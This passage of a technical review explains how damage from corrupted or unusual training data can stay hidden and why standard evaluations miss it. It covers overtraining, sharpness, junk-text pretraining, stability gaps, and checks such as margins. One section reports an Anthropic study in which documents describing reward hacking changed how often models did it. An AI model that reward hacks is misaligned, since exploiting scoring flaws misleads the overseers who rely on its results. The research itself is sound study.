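The researchers tested their account by trying to reverse the change. They inserted a small trainable network between the frozen features and the final layer, with penalties that encouraged a wide spread and a strong leading direction. The cleanly pretrained network then performed best on the ordinary datasets, so better fine-tuning could supply the apparent benefit of noise. On shifted images, the gap between the clean network and the one with 5% noise narrowed.

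They also applied the method to public models pretrained on uncurated web data. For one large CLIP model, accuracy on shifted images rose from 66.9% to 70.5%, but the inserted network without the penalties raised it to 69.5%. These models have no counterparts trained on clean data, so the improvement does not show that noise caused their weaknesses.

### Longer pretraining and hidden fragility

A base model can become more fragile even when its data are sound. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Its developers have published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these checkpoints to follow instructions, choosing for each the learning rate that gave the best results on the new task.

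Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining, up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on conversations with an assistant, the 3-trillion-token version did worse than the version that stopped at 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

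After being fine-tuned to work with images as well, checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher on image tasks but lost more of their earlier abilities. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the checkpoints with the most pretraining ended up worse than earlier ones.

If the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint is treated as the control, the gap starts below zero, because the longer-trained base model is better, and is above zero after fine-tuning. This resembles delayed damage, but the cause is longer training, not a fault in the extra 0.7 trillion tokens. The study therefore shows that a base model can have a weakness that does not show up in its test scores, but it offers no evidence that corrupted data produce such a weakness.

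#### Progressive sensitivity

The public checkpoints come from a single run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the later ones had both more training data and lower learning rates. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate fell to zero in every run.

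They then added random noise of a fixed size to each model's weights and measured how much worse it became at predicting web text. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the same noise harmed it. The researchers call this progressive sensitivity. (Noise of this kind can also serve as a test of a finished model.)

At first, longer training improves a model by more than it increases the harm from the noise. Later, the improvements shrink and the model's growing sensitivity to noise outweighs them. The error after adding noise therefore falls and then rises as training continues, while the error before adding noise falls throughout. With more noise, the rise starts earlier.

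Springer and colleagues derive the same pattern in a simple mathematical model, a linear network with two layers that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let σ_n be the strength of the nth feature, d the width of the network and γ² the variance of the noise. Learning the feature changes the loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ_n)σ_n.

Learning the feature lowers the network's loss by σ_n². But noise in each layer is multiplied by the weights in the other layer, and these grow with every new feature, which adds 2dγ²σ_n to the loss. When σ_n is smaller than 2dγ², learning the feature raises the loss overall.

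Suppose there are three features, with strengths 5, 3 and 1, and that 2dγ² is 2. In the idealised case where the formula is exact, and leaving out a constant that never changes, the losses are:

| Features learned | Loss before noise | Added by noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| First | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First two | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| All three | 0 | 18 | 18 |

A developer who looked only at the second column would choose the fully trained network, although the network with two features withstands the noise better.

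Unlike random noise, fine-tuning pushes the weights in a particular direction, but the same model covers a simple version of it. If fine-tuning changes a feature's strength from σ_pre to σ_ft, the feature adds about (σ_ft − σ_pre)² to the loss on the old task. If pretraining had left the feature out, it would add σ_pre² instead, because fine-tuning cannot create a missing feature in this model. Learning the feature in pretraining therefore leads to a higher loss on the old task if fine-tuning more than doubles the feature's strength.

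#### When fine-tuning brings it out

The small models also behaved this way in real fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate. In practice, developers adjust the learning rate to the model. The extra sensitivity may do no harm if a longer-trained model works best with a much lower learning rate, but its older abilities will get worse if it still needs a high one to learn the new task.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models with 30 million weights on six tasks, using the learning rate that worked best for each. With enough pretraining, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting general web text for four of the six tasks. For two tasks, they also became worse at the new task itself.

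The same pattern did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights and up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, possibly because they were trained on far less data for their size. The decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per weight, whereas the larger models had at most about 430 tokens per weight. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, a 7-billion-weight model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same point. But the start of the decline may depend on something else, and larger models may avoid the problem altogether.

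### Longer training or a falling learning rate?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) explain the results with public checkpoints differently in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They argue that the models become fragile mainly because the learning rate falls during pretraining, not because of the number of tokens alone.

Their argument is based on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upward around the model's current weights. In the simplest form of gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about

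2/η,

where η is the learning rate. A learning rate of 0.01 gives a ceiling of 200, and reducing it to 0.001 raises the ceiling to 2,000. Language models use more complicated training methods, so the formula may not apply to them exactly.

Rofin and colleagues used two public models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of training length. Both models' developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. The researchers estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In both models, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply as the rate fell. When the researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B, forgetting also increased suddenly at the point where the learning rate began to fall.

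The timing is striking, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove causation. A falling learning rate also cannot be the whole explanation, because the learning rate fell to zero in all of Springer and colleagues' small models, and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive.

#### Training without the fall

Yano and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate directly. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, either keeping the learning rate constant after a short warm-up or reducing it in one of several common ways. They then fine-tuned each model to follow instructions, trying a wide range of learning rates. In a second set of experiments, they added mid-training, an intermediate stage on selected high-quality data.

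The table compares the results of models trained at a constant learning rate with the best result from any schedule that reduced the rate. A negative number means the constant rate did worse.

| Model size | Mid-training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | No | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | No | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion | Yes | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion | Yes | −2.1 | +1.1 |

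The ranking reversed in every case, although the 0.3-point advantage is too small to mean much by itself. The clearest reversal was in the 8-billion-weight models with mid-training. The best model before fine-tuning had a constant learning rate in pretraining and a falling one in mid-training. It scored 2.1 points higher than the model with a constant rate in both stages, but 2.5 points lower after fine-tuning.

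These results show that a difference in pretraining can cause the ranking of models to reverse after fine-tuning, even at 8 billion weights, which is close to the size of the models in which Springer and colleagues found no overtraining. However, Yano and colleagues tested the models mainly on commonsense and science questions before fine-tuning, and on following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness afterwards, so some of the reversal may reflect the change of test.

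#### Models that look alike but forget differently

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, avoided this problem by using the same measure before and after. They recorded each model's loss on general web text, then fine-tuned it and recorded the loss again. For a small weight change Δ, the rise in this loss is approximately

½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where H describes how the loss curves in every direction around the base model's weights. The formula has the same form as Störk's, with H in place of the average over old features. If two models change their weights by the same amount and one has five times the curvature in the direction of the change, it will forget five times as much.

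Watts and colleagues compared standard pretraining with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM finds nearby weights with a higher loss, then updates the model to reduce the loss there. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

Researchers pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, either in the standard way or with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), and then fine-tuned them on computer code. Among models that had learned the code equally well, fine-tuning had raised the loss on web text by 0.5 after standard pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM. Yet before fine-tuning, the SAM models had a similar or slightly worse loss on web text. SAM's advantage remained when the researchers compared base models with the same loss, so it did not arise simply because SAM models had learned less in pretraining.

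SAM also helped when the researchers used it only at the end of pretraining. They took a version of OLMo-2-1B that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, either with SAM or in the usual way. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the SAM version had lost 31% less of its performance on general tests than the other.

This is the strongest evidence that two base models can look alike and then forget very different amounts. But the models differed in how they were trained, not in whether their data were corrupted. Connecting the finding to corruption would require showing that corrupted pretraining data increase curvature in the directions that fine-tuning later takes.

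### Low-quality text

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four finished language models and trained them further (continual pretraining) on posts from Twitter/X. In one version of the experiment, the junk data were short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, and the control data were long posts with none. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 instruction-following examples.

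The models trained on junk did worse at reasoning and at finding information in long texts. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers also tested the models before the final fine-tuning, so we can calculate how the gap changed. The table compares the models trained entirely on junk with those trained entirely on control posts. RULER is the long-text test, and all figures are in percentage points.

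| Test | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5.2 | 7.1 | +1.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 6.3 | 7.2 | +1.0 |
| RULER | 51.1 | 19.2 | −31.9 |

A clean test would have shown all three gaps at once. Fine-tuning removed most of the difference on RULER. Xing and colleagues suggest RULER depends mainly on following instructions and retrieving text, which the fine-tuning data helped restore.

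The evidence that the gaps on the ARC tests widened is weak, although the researchers interpret the widening as a sign of deeper harm. Both models improved with fine-tuning, but the control model improved more. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. If the four scores were independent, the 1.9-point change in the gap would have a standard error of 2.9 points. The true error may be smaller because the models answered the same questions, but differences between training runs would add to it.

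The paper's main results also give smaller gaps after fine-tuning for the same model and definition of junk (4.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.4 on ARC-Easy), which would mean the gaps narrowed.

#### Was the harm lasting, and was junk to blame?

Further training on better data repaired only part of the harm. Even after the researchers increased the fine-tuning data from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, the model trained on junk remained 17.3 points below the original model on ARC-Challenge when it had to reason step by step. Training on any posts would probably have caused some of that shortfall, because the control model also scored below the original, at 72.1% compared with 77.2%.

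An extra experiment with randomly chosen posts suggests that much of the harm had little to do with popularity. On RULER, the model scored 89.7% after training on control posts, 76.4% after random posts and 71.0% after junk. Compared with control posts, random posts lowered the score about 70% as much as junk did, and about 85% as much on ARC-Challenge. The control posts were unusually long, whereas about half of all the posts were short enough to meet the length requirement for junk.

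Popularity mattered as well as length. When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, the model did worse after training on popular posts than on unpopular ones.

The size of the weight changes mattered here too. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the gap on RULER after fine-tuning shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3, but the model also learned less from the posts.

In another version of the experiment, a language model labelled posts as junk if their content was superficial or sensational. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on 80% junk performed about as well as the control, scoring 47.9% on ARC-Challenge and 92.9% on RULER, compared with 47.4% and 93.8%. With 100% junk, the scores fell to 42.6% and 86.2%. A minority of better examples seems to have prevented most of the damage, as with the unmarked threes in joint training. But the test before fine-tuning covered only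 the first definition of junk, so it is unclear whether this kind had also done harm that fine-tuning then repaired.

#### Random noise in text

Web text also contains meaningless strings of characters, for example from incorrectly decoded files. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, by Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), reports that training a language model on such noise raised its next-token prediction loss by much less than the share of noise in the data.

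Ru and colleagues found that this loss does not fully determine how well a model performs on later tasks, and that noise may still reduce this performance. The loss is therefore an unreliable test of the base model, and a developer who monitored nothing else might wrongly conclude that the noise was harmless. But the finding does not show that the harm was absent before the later tasks. A more sensitive test might have found it earlier, as with the image classifiers trained on wrong labels.

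### Documents that describe bad conduct

Text that a model sees early in training can also affect how it behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic report preliminary experiments on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model is scored instead of doing the intended task. They trained models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to reward hack, but contained no examples of it. The models then reward hacked either more or less often, depending on the documents.

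The model had to apply a description of its own conduct to new situations, without demonstrations to copy. Searching the training data only for examples of cheating would therefore miss such documents.

The experiments show that descriptions alone can change behaviour, but they don't show that the change is delayed. To establish a delay, researchers would need to compare the model with a control model trained on neutral documents, before and after later training. The test before later training would have to include tasks with flaws to exploit, since a model with no opportunity to cheat might appear undamaged.

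### Training on the output of earlier models

A growing share of web text comes from language models, and training on it can cause a loss that barely changes average scores. Xing and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues (2023 and 2024) in which models trained on such text forgot the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare cases. Suppose, for example, that one text in a thousand concerns a rare disease, and that a model reproduces these proportions perfectly. If it generates 1,000 texts to train the next model, there is a 37% chance that none of them will mention the disease. A model trained only on those texts could not learn about it, and neither could any later model in the chain. If questions about the disease were equally rare in a test, failing all of them would lower average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A separate test of rare diseases would show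 the loss immediately. The main reply to this finding is that it depends on generated text replacing the original data. If developers keep the original texts and add generated ones, the disease can become a smaller share of the data but cannot disappear from it.

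## Why do standard evaluations miss it?

Most developers rely on testing a language model after each stage of training, using data held out from that stage, and averaging the scores. This usually works when the training data are sound. When they are corrupt, developers can miss the damage because of which data the test uses, when they run it or how they average the scores. A targeted test, such as one on rare diseases, can reveal a gap in the model's knowledge, but only if someone thinks to write that test. Without a control run, developers may also misread the damage once it appears.

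### Test data with the same fault

Pawlak and colleagues found masked damage with every pattern of corruption they tried. Accuracy on a validation set split from the corrupted task's own data looked reasonable, while accuracy on clean images was much lower. In the control run, the two figures were almost the same. With LwF on CIFAR-100, the damage was worst when different classes had different kinds of distortion. Right after learning the corrupted task, the network recognised 37.1% of clean images, compared with 78.9% in the control run.

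The level of the validation score gives little warning either, because each task brings new classes and the developer does not know what accuracy to expect. A score of 70% could be poor for easy classes and good for difficult ones.

Most methods for cleaning training data assume that only a small fraction of the examples are bad. This assumption is reasonable for a large dataset with many sources, but the dataset for a single task may be small and come from one supplier, so all of it can be corrupt. For example, if nine in ten images of the digit 3 carry a grey mark, a search for unusual images will flag the unmarked ones.

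Using a model to check the data has a similar weakness. In interviews with 16 practitioners for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026), one engineer described training a first model on human annotations, running it over all the data, and sending any sequence with an unusually high loss back for correction. This method finds isolated mistakes on a scale that human reviewers could not manage. But the model learned from annotations of the same kind, so it tends to accept any defect that runs through all of them.

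With marked digits, such a check might even flag the wrong images. In the earlier example, a marked three scored 1.000 after training and a clean three scored 0.610. The clean three has the higher loss, so the engineer would send it back for correction.

A validation set can also have the same gap as the training data. A product owner who worked with crash recordings told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe crashes destroy the recording equipment. A team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important tenth, which by this person's estimate includes 95% of fatal accidents. A validation set drawn from the same recordings would lack those crashes too.

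### A score taken too early

Even a clean test set can miss the damage because of when the test is run. A test given right after the model learns a task measures how the model performs with its current weights. How later learning will affect that performance also depends on things the score doesn't measure, such as how close the model's correct answers are to the decision threshold and which classes it learns next.

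Even comparison with a control run gives little idea of how bad the damage will become at that point. Four of the fourteen comparisons by Guo and colleagues began with a gap of about three points between the control and corrupted runs and ended with gaps of 8.4 to 19.4 points. Three others began with gaps of 1.1, 1.5 and 1.8 points and ended at 25.1, 18.0 and −1.2. Differences in the learning methods and the marks explain some of this variation, but a developer could not have told from the early gaps alone which runs were in danger.

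Repeating the clean test later would show the damage, but this is not always possible in continual learning. Pawlak and colleagues note that a developer without access to earlier data can monitor only the current task. Such a developer can fill in only the diagonal entries of the accuracy matrix, a(1,1), a(2,2) and so on. Delayed damage to task S appears in column S below the diagonal, where the developer has no measurements.

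### Averages over many classes

Suppose the developer can retest every class but looks only at the average. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with iCaRL on CIFAR-100, final accuracy on the corrupted class was 47.4% in the control run and 28.0% in the corrupted run. With a hundred equally weighted classes, this lowers the average by

(47.4 − 28.0) / 100 ≈ 0.19 points.

CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so an average accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.5 points from the choice of images alone. A 19-point loss in one of the 100 classes lowers the average by 0.19 points, which is too small to notice. With ten classes, the same loss would lower the average by 1.9 points, which is easier to see but also easy to attribute to ordinary forgetting.

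Gains on other tasks can cancel the loss entirely in an average. Pawlak and colleagues applied a single kind of distortion to both classes of one CIFAR-10 task and trained with EWC. Final accuracy on clean images of that task was 4.2%, about four-fifths lower than the 20.0% in the control run. But the average over all five tasks was slightly higher in the corrupted run, at 18.6% versus 18.2%, because the other tasks ended about three to six points higher. The researchers give no measure of spread for these figures, so the small rise in the average may be chance.

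Per-class accuracy would show such a loss, but it is noisier than overall accuracy. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so a class accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five points. Two or three of the 100 classes would fall by more than two standard errors by chance.

### What happens between tests

Researchers in continual learning usually test a network when it finishes a task. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (2022), De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars instead tested after every weight update. They found that accuracy on old tasks often dropped sharply as soon as a new task began, then partly or fully recovered before that task ended, a pattern they called the stability gap.

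To measure it, they took the lowest accuracy on each old task at any time after the network had learned it. If A_i(n) is the accuracy on task i after update n, the average minimum accuracy after k tasks is

(1 / (k − 1)) Σ min_n A_i(n),

where the sum covers the k − 1 earlier tasks. They trained a network with experience replay on MiniImagenet, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, divided into 20 tasks. At the end, average accuracy was 32.9%. The average minimum depended on how often they tested:

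| Updates between tests | Average minimum accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 |

Some of this pattern arises because more tests give more chances to find a low value. The 32.9% also includes the task the network had just learned, but excluding it would lower the figure only to about 31%. The network had therefore almost completely stopped recognising each task's images at some point after learning that task.

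In another experiment, De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three copies of MNIST, each rotated further than the last. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. Comparing only the final scores would have greatly underestimated the effect of making the tasks less alike.

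The researchers explain the drop by looking at the forces on the weights when a new task begins. In EWC, for example, the penalty pulls weight i back with a force of

λF_i(θ_i − θ*_i).

At the first update θ_i still equals θ*_i, so the force is zero and the new task alone determines how the weights change. The force appears only after the weights have moved. Replay works similarly. A network that has learned its stored images well has almost no error on them to correct at first, so it loses some of what it knew and then relearns it. This explanation fits gradient episodic memory less well, because that method is supposed to block harmful updates from the start but had an even larger stability gap than replay.

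Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) later found the same pattern when networks kept all their old data. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents to balance a simulated pole on a series of tasks that differed only in how the input described the pole's position and movement. Every update used equal amounts of experience from each task so far. All four algorithms they tried still got worse at earlier tasks after at least one switch to a new task. For two of these, moving the weights in a straight line from one checkpoint to the next would have caused almost no drop in performance, so the drop came from the path the weights took during training.

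The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports the clearest drops with optimisers that build up momentum, because they overshoot when the task changes. In one experiment, a network that had first learned two kinds of vehicle forgot little while learning animals, but its accuracy on the first task dropped when it began learning more vehicles.

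It is less clear how much these temporary drops contribute to lasting forgetting. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats the two as distinct and reduces the temporary drop by introducing each new task gradually. *STABLE* (2026) introduces an optimiser that pulls the weights back more strongly after a switch. This optimiser substantially improved final retention, which suggests some of the early loss would otherwise have become permanent.

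The stability gap occurs even with uncorrupted data, so it is not delayed damage. But corruption could make the recovery less complete, because relearning mostly marked threes may do little to restore accuracy on clean ones. Guo and colleagues reported accuracy only at the end of each task, so their results do not show whether the network lost accuracy on clean threes in the first few updates on fives or gradually over the task.

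### A robot model that seemed to forget nothing

A developer could test every old task, separately and often, and still see no damage if the tests resemble the training data too closely. The clearest evidence comes from Ruiz and colleagues, who trained the robot-control model Pi0 on sequences of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm does things like putting a bowl on a plate. The tasks came in four sets of ten. After each task, the researchers stored 1,000 frames, and they drew half of each later training batch from the stored frames.

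They then tested the model on the ordinary tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the same tasks by changing the background, the lighting, the camera angle, the layout of the objects, the robot's starting position or the wording of the instruction, or by adding noise to the sensors.

The researchers measured forgetting by comparing the success rate right after the model learned a task with its success rate at every later checkpoint. They averaged the drops for each task and then across the ten tasks. A negative value means later training improved performance.

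| Set of tasks | Success after learning, ordinary | Success after learning, altered | Average later drop, ordinary | Average later drop, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | 0.64 | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | 0.47 | −0.017 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.036 | 0.16 |

The model forgot almost nothing on the ordinary tasks but lost most of its ability on the altered versions. The first result agrees with an earlier study by Liu and colleagues (2026), which Ruiz and colleagues set out to reproduce. LIBERO-10 has the smallest drop only because the model rarely succeeded on it to begin with. The averages also count the last task in each set as a drop of zero, since no training followed it. Leaving that task out raises the average drop for LIBERO-10 to about 0.18, the same as the average success rate right after learning.

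The altered scenes were harder from the start, which explains part of the difference between the two tests. Right after learning, a change in the robot's starting position usually lowered performance the most, and a change in lighting the least. But the researchers used the same altered scenes each time, so the later drop came from further training.

#### Information the model could no longer use

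Ruiz and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had lost the information it needed or could no longer use it. They recorded the model's internal activity and fitted linear probes, simple formulas that used this activity to predict the position of the robot's hand or of the object it had to move.

The researchers scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average position and negative for anything worse. Probes fitted and tested on ordinary scenes worked best. The same probes usually failed badly on altered scenes, where the median R² for the object's position was −1.32 in one part of the model and −3.33 in another. But new probes fitted on altered scenes recovered much of the accuracy.

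The information about positions was therefore still present in most cases, but in a different form. A formula fitted to extract positions from the model's activity in ordinary scenes did not work in altered ones. The researchers suggest that the parts of the model that choose its actions had the same problem. During training, the part that processes camera images changed little, while the part that produces actions changed most.

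This explanation is plausible but incomplete. For the hand's position, the probes carried over from ordinary scenes did worst in 96.6% of the combinations of task and checkpoint. In each set of tasks, 10 of the 55 combinations come from right after the model learned a task, so the mismatch was probably already common while the model still succeeded in many altered scenes. The mismatch may have worsened with further training, but its presence alone cannot explain the collapse. Ruiz and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they tested only one model, in a single training run for each set of tasks.

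This study used sound training data, so it offers no evidence about corruption itself, but corruption could be similarly difficult to detect. If a replay memory and a validation set both came from corrupted data, validation accuracy could stay high for the whole sequence while accuracy on clean data fell.

### Blaming the latest task

When the damage becomes visible, a developer will probably look first at whatever changed most recently. In the digit experiment with the fast gradient sign method, accuracy on unaltered threes fell by 38 points while the network learned fives. The images of fives were uncorrupted, but a developer might not have thought it worthwhile to inspect the threes, since the network had passed its test on them two tasks earlier.

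An experiment could seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis. If the developer retrained the network without the fives, accuracy on threes would probably stay much higher, and the fives would look like the cause. But in the control run, where the threes were unaltered, learning the same fives lowered accuracy by only 6 points, compared with 38. About 32 points were therefore lost only because the network learned altered threes and then fives, and changing either task would have avoided most of the loss. The alterations were the fault to correct, because the fives were a legitimate part of the training.

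The other likely suspect is the test data, which may have become harder. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, show how to check this for a model whose data change over the years. If A(t,τ) is the accuracy of a model trained on data from time t and tested on data from time τ, they calculate

A(t,τ) / A(τ,τ).

The denominator is the accuracy of a model trained on data from the test period. A ratio near 1 means the older model does about as well as a new one would.

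One example uses American high-school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013, which a model has to classify by gender. A model trained on portraits up to about 1970 had an accuracy of about 99% on portraits from that period and 77% on later ones. This 22-point drop overstates how badly the model failed to keep up with changing styles. The model had about 90% of the accuracy of models trained on the later portraits, which implies that those models scored about 86%. Roughly 13 points of the drop therefore came from the later portraits being harder to classify, and 9 from the model being out of date.

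This comparison can rule out harder data as the whole explanation, but it cannot show that corruption is the cause, because a model trained on recent data differs from the old one in everything it has learned. Showing that requires a control run.

### How late do people find data faults in practice?

Developers of deployed systems rarely have such a comparison, and their accounts suggest that data faults can stay hidden for a long time. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people building AI systems for uses such as cancer detection, road safety and wildlife protection in India, the United States and several African countries. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with data leads to a series of harmful effects later in a project, and 45.3% had experienced two or more.

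The practitioners had no clear early signs to look for and mostly measured the whole system, such as its accuracy, rather than the data. The slowest cascades came from differences between tidy training data and the physical world. These sometimes took two or three years to appear, and almost always appeared after deployment. For example, models trained on spotless images to detect eye disease failed when the images had small specks of dust on them. In other cases, poor documentation led teams to discard data or waste work, and they usually discovered the problem by chance while looking through individual examples.

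In one wildlife project, a model predicted where poachers would strike. The developers did not learn that most poaching attacks were missing from their data until after deployment, when patrollers disputed the predicted locations. A test set drawn from the same records could not have revealed the gap.

These cases are good evidence of late discovery, but most do not look like delayed damage in the sense used here. The dust on the images is a distribution shift that a more realistic test could have revealed before deployment, and the missing attacks are closer to masked damage. The model did not have to learn anything more before it failed in either case. The figures are also self-reported, and the researchers found some participants through personal contacts and referrals, so the percentages do not measure how common such problems are in AI projects generally.

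Interviews by Gopinath and colleagues (2026) help explain why tracing a fault is hard. Separate teams often handled the data sources, the models and the checks, and nobody was responsible for the whole chain. A defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct before anyone noticed it. In older driving systems, engineers could inspect perception, planning and control separately. When a single network turns camera images into steering, they have to run experiments to find out which data caused a mistake. In one case, an uneven mix of regions in the training data showed up as the model favouring one direction.

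OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's language models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. A single mention was harmless, and there was no sudden fall in an evaluation score to point to a particular change. The habit became hard to miss only over several generations of models. OpenAI attributes it to the incentives that shape a model's behaviour, so it is not an example of corrupted data, but it shows how a change that is trivial in any one answer can escape routine tests through repeated rounds of development.

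## Which checks would reveal the damage earlier?

The checks that need the least computation examine the new data, while those that need the most train a copy of the model further to see which old abilities get worse. Researchers have tried most of these checks only on clean data or on heavy corruption such as blur, so we can only infer much of the case for using them against delayed damage. Almost all of the checks also need some clean examples of each class, which a developer has to collect separately from the training data.

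### Compare the new data with data from another source

Before training on a new task, a developer can gather a few hundred examples of the same classes from a different camera or supplier, check them by hand, and compare them with the incoming batch. Comparing averages will reveal some faults. For example, if 90% of the batch's images of the digit 3 have a corner pixel at brightness 32, and clean images have black corners, that pixel's average brightness across images of the digit 3 is 28.8 in the batch and 0 in the reference set.

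A more general method is to train a small classifier to predict which of the two sources an image came from. If the sources match, its accuracy on unseen images will be about 50%. With the marked threes, it could reach 95% using the corner alone, because it would classify every reference image and 90% of the batch correctly. Guo and colleagues did not try this. A faint mark would be harder to find in photographs, because their corners vary.

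Two sources can differ without either being faulty. A new camera may produce good images that a classifier can easily separate from the old ones, so someone has to check how the images differ. If both sources used the same faulty camera, the comparison would miss the fault. Comparing threes with the digits the network has already learned would not help either, since a new class always looks different from the old ones.

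After training, the developer can test the model on the same clean reference images. A few hundred are enough to reveal most masked damage, such as the early gaps of 14 to 42 points in three of the CIFAR-100 experiments by Pawlak and colleagues.

Delayed damage takes more images to detect. Among 100 clean threes, the network that Guo and colleagues trained with orthogonal weights modification (OWM) would have misclassified about seven, compared with one at most in the control run. With iCaRL, the expected number of errors is 1.3, compared with 0.2 in the control run, and that difference is too small to detect. With 1,000 clean threes, the iCaRL numbers rise to about 13 and 2. The developer would then know that something was wrong, but not how bad it would become.

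If hand-checked examples are scarce, it is sensible to use them in the first task. Pawlak and colleagues found that corruption in that task did by far the most harm to later training, and they note that developers usually have more control over it than over any other task.

### Track margins and loss as well as accuracy

Accuracy falls only when a right answer becomes wrong. The margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the score of its strongest competitor, shows how close a right answer is to becoming wrong. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the margin in a simple model of forgetting, in which a language model forgets a fact when later training raises a wrong answer's score, relative to the correct one's, by more than the margin.

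The earlier example of marked and clean threes shows how much sooner a margin could reveal the damage than accuracy could. Clean threes scored an average of 0.610 after training on marked images and 1 in the control run, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in both. On 100 clean threes, the two runs would differ in accuracy by about 8 points, or three times the standard error, and in average score by 0.39, or about 34 times the standard error.

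#### Six measures of forgetting

Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *The Gentle Collapse*, propose six measures that use all of a classifier's output probabilities. Let p be the probability of the true class, p_max the highest probability given to any class, r the rank of the true class (1 for the most probable) and C the number of classes. The measures for one image are:

- confusion margin: 1 + p − p_max
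- true-label rank: 1 − (r − 1)/(C − 1)
- log rank: 1 − ln r / ln C
- reciprocal rank: (C − r) / ((C − 1)r)
- confidence: p
- normalised KL: 1 − min(−ln p, ln C) / ln C.

Each is then averaged over the test images, and higher is better. Anwar and colleagues give an example with four classes in which two models misclassify the same image. Model A gives the true class a probability of 0.48 and the other classes 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01. Model B gives the true class 0.05 and the others 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. The formulas produce these values:

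| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Confusion margin | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| True-label rank | 0.67 | 0 |
| Log rank | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.33 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Normalised KL | 0.47 | 0 |

The researchers trained a network with replay on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes, and recorded the measures after every epoch. When the second task began, accuracy on the first task's classes fell almost to zero within a few epochs, while the confusion margin and true-label rank declined gradually over many more.

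Anwar and colleagues also collected 31 observations in which accuracy on a class was exactly 0%. The middle half of the confusion margins ranged from 0.32 to 0.50. They interpret this spread as a difference in how thoroughly the network had forgotten each class. But the network's confidence in the true class was almost always close to zero in these cases, so the margin was nearly 1 − p_max and mostly reflected the network's confidence in a wrong answer.

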